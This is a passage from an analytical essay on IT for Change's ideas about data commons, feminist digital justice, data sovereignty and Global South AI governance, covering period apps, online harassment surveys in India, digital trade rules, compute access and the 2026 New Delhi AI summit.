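They suggest that trusts manage the patient records of public health systems, and that groups of volunteers pool data for open science under rules they write themselves. Health co-operatives could provide local care, perhaps with their own period apps. Access to the data would follow the rules of the semi-commons.

Gurumurthy and Chami worry that patients who rely on underfunded public hospitals will otherwise have to give up their data to get basic care. They also object to private institutions controlling access to data. During the pandemic, Facebook helped run a health survey in more than 67 countries, and researchers who wanted the unaggregated responses needed approval from both Facebook and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

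In their semi-commons paper they had doubted that trusts and co-operatives could change who owns data. Public hospitals are an easier case because they already hold the records and don't have to get them from a platform company.

Period apps are a harder case. Chami and colleagues recommend drip and Periodical, two open-source trackers, and Oky, which UNICEF made for girls. All three store data on the user's phone, which protects her privacy very well but leaves no data to pool. Gurumurthy and Chami recognise that they have to balance minimal sharing against the public interest in access, but they leave that task to institutions that don't exist yet. Ambika Tandon, one of the activists interviewed for the app study, had a more practical idea. The app would ask each user whether a named institution could use her data for research on a particular topic. That would create a pool, though probably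 a smaller one, and it is very close to what Kovacs and Jain mean by consent.

### Abortion after the Dobbs ruling

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the constitution gives no right to abortion. Tiwari and colleagues, whose essay draws on work by Gurumurthy and Chami, argue that stronger privacy law is not an adequate response. They write that the American abortion rights movement had defended abortion as a private choice and lost sight of whether women could afford care or raise children in decent conditions. They want a ban on apps that profile users for market research, a law specific to the sector, and a data commons that serves reproductive justice.

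The point about affordable care is persuasive, but the essay's evidence mostly supports privacy. Its main case is from Nebraska, where police used Facebook messages to investigate a mother who had helped her 17-year-old daughter end a pregnancy. Tiwari and colleagues wrongly attribute the prosecution to a law that Dobbs brought into force. The abortion took place before the ruling, and prosecutors relied on Nebraska's existing ban on abortions after 20 weeks. The police got the messages with a warrant, so the family would have been protected by encryption that kept Facebook from reading them, but not by collective rights over aggregate data.

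They also warn that location data can be dangerous even after a company removes the names, since it can show which clinics get many visitors from other states. This is a serious problem for the commons itself, because a state that bans abortion could easily pass the law it would need to request such data under the semi-commons.

### The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice

IT for Change brought the collective view to a joint programme with Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN), a network of feminists from the Global South. The two organisations convened 36 scholars and activists from the Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America between August 2021 and December 2022. The Working Group on Feminist Digital Justice (2023) produced a background paper and a declaration. Five rapporteurs from DAWN and IT for Change worked on the background paper, and Chami and Gurumurthy gave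 editorial guidance and reviewed it. The declaration expresses the whole group's views, so it is weaker evidence of Chami's own views than the working paper.

*The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice* (2023), by DAWN and IT for Change, has four parts, on the economy, society, the state and governance. It calls for binding law on AI in place of voluntary ethics, and for women-led, worker-owned platforms. It demands public money for community networks, a right to social care, and an end to sexual and reproductive surveillance "against any group of individuals". It also calls for international taxes to help pay for fairer digital economies in the Global South.

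The group holds that large aggregate datasets should be a commons, and that they belong neither to the firms that collect them nor to individuals. The UN's Declaration on the Right to Development recognises all peoples' sovereignty over their natural wealth, and the group would extend that sovereignty to data.

The background paper explains some of these demands. For example, rating systems on gig-work platforms reward people who work very long hours, so a woman who splits her day around childcare loses out. The paper recommends that feminists organise with farmers' and workers' movements, build co-operative platforms, and resist copying EU data law into countries with different histories. The group is also hopeful that robots could free women from menial work.

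Neither text explains how a commons would make decisions. A drivers' union can hold a vote, but it is much less clear how a country's women would decide who may study their menstrual data.

### Who speaks for the collective?

The strongest reason for caution comes from Kovacs and Ranganathan, who write that commons in India, such as drinking wells, have often excluded people by caste and gender. They also show how a vague "community" can help the state. India's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 began by saying that data belongs to Indians, but a few lines later it made the government the trustee of that data, with the power to decide who could use it. In *India’s Conception of Community Data and Addressing Concerns for Access to Justice*, de Souza and Bhardwaj (2024) try to repair the idea of community data. They would ask how people come to be identified as members of a community and whether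 they have the capacity to take part.

IT for Change has its own evidence on how families and colleges can treat young women. For *Born digital, Born free?*, Gurumurthy, Vasudevan and Chami (2019) surveyed 881 college women aged 19 to 23 in the southern states of Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and held 14 focus groups and 44 interviews. IT for Change reports that 326 of the women surveyed, or 37%, had faced abuse, harassment or unwanted behaviour online. Of these, 44% had experienced stalking or repeated demands for a sexual relationship, and 39% had experienced leaks of personal information or fake profiles. The headline figure of over 80% for online sexual harassment must also be a share of the 326, or roughly 30% of everyone surveyed.

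Only 10% of the 326 went to the police and 13% to their college. More than half did not seek help from parents or relatives, and nearly half of those feared losing their phone or laptop. In interviews and group discussions, the researchers heard of women in Kerala who had to share passwords with male relatives, and of women in Tamil Nadu who could go online only on a brother's phone. College students don't represent all young women in the region, and women who didn't go to college may well have less freedom. The Tribune's *Research exposes how women in India are being abused, shamed and silenced* describes the same barriers in later research, including police who advised victims to leave social media.

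IT for Change's later study *Profitable Provocations* (2022), which Chami also worked on, covered a week of Twitter mentions of 20 Indian women in public life. The abuse varied greatly with each woman's political position. So even among prominent women, the average is a poor guide to what any one of them faces.

The 2019 study recommended a new law on sexual harassment, based on privacy, consent and dignity, to replace the use of obscenity law. It also recommended adding gender and sexual orientation to the hate-speech provisions. Under its proposals, platform companies would have a duty of care, publish yearly figures on complaints, and answer to a regulator that could penalise senior managers. India has done part of this through rules issued in 2021, which gave platforms 24 hours to act on complaints about intimate images and required monthly reports from the largest. But the new criminal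 code, in force since July 2024, still doesn't name gender in its main hate-speech section. A woman could use most of these protections without the agreement of her family or community, which many of the women surveyed lacked.

Gurumurthy and Chami write that data collectives would need rules against "elite capture" and "local patriarchies", and that a person's control over how much she shares must be inviolable. So a woman who disagrees with her health co-operative could keep her data out of it. By their own argument, though, this won't protect her from what the co-operative learns from everyone else. If its figures show that most young wives in a village use contraception, her in-laws will suspect that she does too.

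She needs limits on data use that no majority can vote to remove, such as the declaration's ban on reproductive surveillance and Kovacs and Jain's ban on selling aggregated data. These limits should be in place before any collective is formed, and supporters of individual and collective control could both accept them.

### Is "sovereignty" the right idea?

"Data sovereignty" can mean an individual's control of her own data or a state's authority over data in its territory. Gurumurthy and Chami add a third meaning, people's right to decide democratically what data and the intelligence drawn from it should be used for. They want this right to protect equality of autonomy, which individual privacy rights cannot secure alone.

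Critics doubt that the word "sovereignty" can be separated from the state. Dutta and Mazumdar (2025), in *Our data, ourselves*, argue that the Indian government talks of resisting foreign technology companies while it watches its own citizens and works with the foreign companies it prefers. They cite the communication scholar Ulises Mejias, who objects that sovereignty turns migrants and refugees into outsiders. This matters for health data, since a migrant worker may depend on a clinic in a place where nobody counts her as part of the community. Raghunath, in *Critical Data Governance*, criticises both states and corporations and, like Kovacs and Jain, starts from relational autonomy.

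Dutta and Mazumdar would still keep the word. They held four online roundtables with ten activists and scholars, and found people using it to make grassroots demands, such as for governments to be open about the data they hold. Ten sympathetic participants can show that activists find the word useful, but not that it restrains a government.

There is also a tactical case for the word "sovereignty". Developing countries have spent decades establishing sovereignty over natural resources in UN texts, and the declaration draws on that precedent, which "democratic control" would lack. But sovereignty normally means final authority, and a woman who disagrees with her community about her own medical records needs someone she can appeal to.

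## AI governance seen from the Global South

In 2019 most discussion of AI governance concerned human rights, jobs, the public sphere or weapons. In *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2019) objected that all four debates ignored how AI was shifting economic power, and so did not address equality of autonomy. At worst, they thought, these debates left individuals to cope with the digital economy on their own.

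### The case for the mainstream remedies

The usual remedies have a good record against particular harms. In February 2020 a Dutch court relied on human rights law to stop SyRI, a system that searched linked government records for likely welfare fraud. Audits have worked too. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 20.8% of the time, and a year later a follow-up audit found an error rate of 1.5%. Ethical principles are weaker, but they can become law. The EU's AI Act, for example, takes its definition of AI largely from the OECD's non-binding principles. Retraining can keep people employed whoever owns the machines. Weapons bans have a precedent in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before the lasers came into use.

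A government can do all of this without first settling who should own the world's data, which could take decades.

### What the four debates leave out

Gurumurthy and Chami's example is farm data, which privacy law barely covers. Suppose a tractor company collects soil and yield readings from ten thousand farms and trains a model to predict harvests. Even if an audit finds the model equally accurate for large and small farms, the company can sell its predictions to grain traders. This weakens the farmers' bargaining position, though nobody has suffered discrimination or lost any privacy.

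Their objection also applies to retraining, which depends on nearby employers hiring the people it trains. In *Towards Regenerative AI*, an IT for Change conference report, Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya (2026) mention specialised courses whose graduates struggled to find relevant work because local firms couldn't use their skills. They give no numbers, but the problem is familiar in development economics.

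Fact-checking and labels on fake videos do not change the advertising business that rewards companies for holding people's attention. Participants at the conference thought even breaking up the big firms would achieve little if each resulting company kept selling targeted advertising.

The economic argument is least useful on weapons, because public ownership of a targeting system would not make it less deadly. The argument does draw attention to companies that sell ordinary commercial software to armies, which a ban on a particular weapon can miss.

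### Data flows and source code

Gurumurthy and Chami also argue that two promises rich countries have sought in trade agreements keep poorer countries from building their own AI. The promises are to let data cross borders freely and not to make foreign companies disclose their source code, the human-readable text of a program. They say that a country's data leaves without compensation, foreign companies train models on it, and the country then pays to use models it cannot inspect.

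Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* made the same argument in 2024, when governments were negotiating a UN compact on digital cooperation. Its best example is genetic data. Public databases give anyone free, anonymous access to gene sequences, so a drug company can use a sequence from a plant in another country without the permission or payment that the Nagoya Protocol was meant to secure.

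Governments have since tried another answer to that problem by setting up the Cali Fund under the UN's biodiversity convention. The fund asks companies that profit from such sequences to pay in, while the databases stay open. Payment is voluntary, which is a serious weakness, but the fund shows that a country can claim a share of the gains without keeping its data at home.

The WTO's deputy director-general, Johanna Hill, takes the opposite view of trade, arguing in ANI's *Trade can drive global AI diffusion* that open trade is how AI goods and services reach the rest of the world. Trade Experettes' *Digital services trade “must-haves” for MC13* adds that small service firms in developing countries are among those that gain most from open markets. For example, a bookkeeping firm in Nairobi with clients in London would pay more for storage if it had to keep every file on a Kenyan server.

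Keeping data in the country doesn't make it available to local firms. Google still controls Indian search records even if it stores them in Mumbai. A right of access would help an Indian developer far more than a rule about where the servers are, so Gurumurthy and Chami's case for the semi-commons is stronger than their case against data flows.

The argument for access to source code is stronger for regulation than for AI development. Access would help a labour inspector find out how an app sets drivers' pay. It would help a country build AI much less, because the standard tools for training models are already public, and what a model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some agreements do allow such inspections. The 2020 pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects source code and algorithms but lets regulators demand them for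 a specific investigation.

Gurumurthy and Chami's side has done better at the WTO than they might have expected. In October 2023 the United States dropped its support for the rules on data flows and source code, partly to keep room to regulate its own technology companies. TECHNATION, a Canadian industry group, regretted the decision and urged the other countries to carry on. Those countries left both rules out of the text they settled on in July 2024, and the ones that want the agreement are still moving it forward. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that its coordinators, Australia, Japan and Singapore, met in June to discuss next steps. Critics call the agreement illegal, arguing that all members must consent before an agreement is added to the WTO's rulebook.

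Governments now make most digital trade rules in bilateral and regional deals, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2025). India, which had long resisted such rules, accepted a source-code clause in the trade agreement it signed with Britain in July 2025.

### Two forecasts from 2019

Gurumurthy and Chami cited a forecast that AI would displace over 40% of the world's workers within 15 to 25 years, or between 2034 and 2044. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had said something similar on American television in January 2019, but when the interviewer repeated it, Lee changed "displaced" to "displaceable".

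Losses on that scale have not appeared in global figures so far. The International Labour Organization put global unemployment at about 5% in 2025, lower than in 2019. It also estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations that generative AI could affect to some degree, with 34% in rich countries and 11% in the poorest. Neither figure is strong evidence either way, because AI has improved faster than most people expected in 2019, and because people who lose good jobs in countries without unemployment benefits usually take worse ones and so aren't counted as unemployed.

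Their other forecast was that developing countries would get 11% of the economic gains from AI in 2030. This seems to come from a 2017 projection by the consultancy PwC, which expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. PwC projected gains of $0.5 trillion for Latin America and $1.2 trillion for a group made up of Africa, Oceania and the less developed parts of Asia, which together make 10.8% of the total. That share leaves out China, which PwC expected to gain $7 trillion. If China counts as a developing country, as it does in much UN work, the share rises to 55%.

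Nobody measures the gains from AI country by country, so the forecast cannot be checked yet. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Their estimate supports the general worry, but it is also a projection.

### What IT for Change asks for now

IT for Change developed its current programme at a conference in Bengaluru in late 2025. It organised the event with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and had support from the European Commission. Chami helped design the event and was one of its rapporteurs, but Shobhit S. and colleagues wrote the conference report and Gurumurthy reviewed it.

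IT for Change and its co-creators use "regenerative AI", or ReGenAI, to mean AI that local people control and that serves public ends within ecological limits. IT for Change's short statement, *ReGen AI*, rejects "the current AI paradigm" and calls for a New Deal on work, diversified economies, plural forms of knowledge and the environment. The endorsement page, *ReGenAI*, lists 44 outside co-creators and 15 members of IT for Change's team, including Chami. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, endorsed the statement in February 2026.

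The conference report makes more specific recommendations, including pay for all working time, limits on automated dismissal, and preference for domestic AI in public purchasing. It also proposes taxes on AI profits and a public research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Firms would have to show that a system was safe and benefited the public before deploying it.

Some of its evidence needs checking. Shobhit S. and colleagues report the view that platforms often respond to wage floors, like New York's for ride-hailing drivers, by signing up more workers, so that each earns less. But in New York, where the city had already capped new vehicle licences, Uber and Lyft stopped taking on new drivers in 2019 and later locked some drivers out of the apps when demand was low. Wage floors can clearly have side effects, but a regulator who expected an influx of new drivers would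 have been unprepared for the apps shutting drivers out.

A second text, *AI Governance from the South: Redlines to Baselines* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), turns the discussion at a New Delhi roundtable into a list of demands. The roundtable took place on 18 February 2026, during the city's AI summit. Chami helped design it and ran its group on AI markets. The brief lists 49 participants, who did not sign it. The organisers included the Global Digital Justice Forum, an alliance that includes IT for Change, and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London.

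A *baseline* is a condition that AI must meet at every stage, from mining the minerals for chips to using the finished system. A *redline* is the point at which a breach makes the system unacceptable. This definition of a redline is broader than the usual one, a ban on certain uses. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a chatbot can be lawful even if the people who labelled its training data earned less than the minimum wage. Shobhit S. and Sanjay would bar a system whose makers couldn't document those workers' conditions.

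| Area | Examples of baselines | Examples of redlines |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Fair access to computing power, data and skilled people; competition rules set in advance | Exclusive deals and takeovers that shut out rivals |
| Labour | The lead firm shares legal liability with its subcontractors | Work that exposes people to traumatic material without enforceable safeguards |
| Ecology | Public, audited figures on energy and water use | Data centres built without the consent of affected communities |
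| Democracy | Independent oversight of AI in policing | Predictive policing, mass facial recognition and autonomous weapons |

The labour demands are the most persuasive. Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that after lawsuits over conditions for content moderators in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. Shared liability would still apply to Meta if it moved the work again, provided a court somewhere could enforce it. The long-delayed treaty on business and human rights would help with enforcement.

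Other demands are too vague to enforce. The brief would forbid AI that exceeds "defined ecological thresholds" but doesn't define those thresholds. It would also forbid market structures that "entrench concentration" but gives regulators no criteria for recognising them.

Shobhit S. and Sanjay are too quick to dismiss AI safety as a focus on technical and "often speculative" risks that distracts from present inequality. A dangerous model would harm people in Nairobi as well as San Francisco, and those in Nairobi would have had less say over its release. Shobhit S. and Sanjay's idea of baselines could easily include safety tests before release, but none of the redlines concerns what a model can do.

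Two of their aims also conflict. They want poorer countries to build their own computing capacity, which requires data centres, but they also want strict limits on data centres and local consent for them. IT for Change responds by favouring small models built for one task. These suit crop advice or translation, but a country that relied on them would still have to rent the most capable models from abroad.

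### The New Delhi summit

India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first in its series to be held in the Global South. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces how the agenda changed. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. By New Delhi, the emphasis had moved to AI diffusion, adoption and development.

More than 100 countries took part in the India AI Impact Summit and 88 signed its declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026). Like the declarations of earlier summits, it isn't binding. In a policy brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Narayanan and Danish view the summit favourably and want the UN to build on its momentum (*Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes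 to Impact*, 2026).

Development was now at the centre of the agenda, as Gurumurthy and Chami had urged in 2019. But this was only half of what IT for Change wanted, because spreading AI is a different goal from owning it. If a hundred million more Indians start using an American chatbot, the summit's organisers could count that as success, while on Gurumurthy and Chami's theory it would add to the American company's intelligence capital.

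Civil society groups disagree about how much access the summit gave them. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* criticises both Paris and New Delhi for keeping them away from the negotiating tables. IT for Change was closer to the official programme than most. The Bengaluru conference was an official pre-summit event, and Global Solutions Initiative's *Shaping a pro human AI future* records a roundtable on public purchasing that IT for Change organised with the Australian government. That gave it an audience of officials, which is much less than a say in the negotiated text.

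The UN offers a slower route through a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which both came out of the compact that governments adopted in September 2024. UNCTAD reports that the Dialogue was due to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The next is in New York in May 2027. Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* advises Global South countries to agree on common positions before the New York session. That may be hard. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that these countries will cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and local-language data, because they differ so much in what they can build and how they want to regulate.

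### Is data or computing power scarcer?

In Gurumurthy and Chami's theory, data is the main source of power, and some people in the Global South still see it as their strongest source of leverage. In December 2025, Shikoh Gitau, who runs the African AI company Qhala, listed data sets, population and rare minerals as a "bargaining chip" (Lokmat Times, 2025). But IT for Change's own recent texts put much more weight on computing power. Shobhit S. and colleagues call control over chip design and supply a geopolitical chokepoint. They point out that many "Indic" AI models, trained on Indian data, still run on American companies' cloud services.

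India is trying to fix this with public money. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes a plan to provide over 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, as public infrastructure. By 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 in a single complex in Memphis. If the aim is to match the leading laboratories, a lack of computing power holds India back more than a lack of data, and more Indian data would not make up for it.

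A less ambitious aim looks more realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about three days on 38,000 comparable chips. The GPU-hour figure excludes research and failed attempts, and India's chips are spread over many sites and users, so the real job would take much longer, but it would still be within reach of a large developing country.

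A country may not need to train such a model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and adapt it. With *open-weight* models, most of the remaining cost is in running them for millions of people, and adapting them is often held back by a lack of good local data. Bot Populi's article describes a translation model that Meta released, covering 200 languages. The small African groups Ghana NLP and Lesan did better than Meta in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, because they knew the languages, though they had far less computing power. Even so, according to the article, Meta's announcement drove investment away from local companies. Those companies couldn't simply build products on Meta's model, because Meta had published the weights for non-commercial use only.

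American export policy makes the dependence on chips more serious. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it announced a wider rule that would have capped most countries, including India, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years unless they got special permission. It withdrew the rule that May, before the caps took effect. India had done nothing to cause either decision. A law on data sharing would not protect India from the next one, though open weights already on Indian servers would keep working.

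So the 2019 theory needs correcting for the most advanced AI, where chips and the money to buy them matter more than data. It applies better to farming, health and language tools, where a poorer country can get a good general model for free but a private company holds the local records it needs.

### Who benefits when a country controls its data?

Shobhit S. and colleagues are sceptical of national control for its own sake. They warn that promoting domestic platforms can replace dependence on American firms with dependence on domestic monopolies. They add that ministries often keep AI contracts secret by citing confidentiality clauses and national security.

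India's record supports them, because companies and the police have benefited from data that was under national control throughout. By July 2019 the transport ministry had earned ₹65 crore (about $9 million) by opening its vehicle and driving-licence databases to 87 private companies and 32 government bodies. The drivers had no choice about being in the databases and got no share of the money. In 2020, over privacy concerns, the ministry scrapped its policy of selling the data in bulk. That March, the home minister told Parliament that police had identified people in the Delhi riots by using facial recognition software with driving-licence and voter records.

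The best evidence on the other side is UPI, India's public payment network, which hundreds of millions of people use to send money instantly between any two banks. But they benefit because every bank and app has to work with every other and because the government keeps ordinary payments free. National ownership of data has little to do with these benefits, and two apps with American owners, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handled over four-fifths of the payments in 2025.

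India now wants to use data from its public systems to build domestic AI. Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank in Mumbai, argues that this must not weaken the legal safeguards on how officials collect and use the data. IT for Change would go further and extend freedom-of-information law to AI in public services. If such a rule had covered the licence databases, drivers could have asked which companies were buying their records and what the police software did with their photographs.
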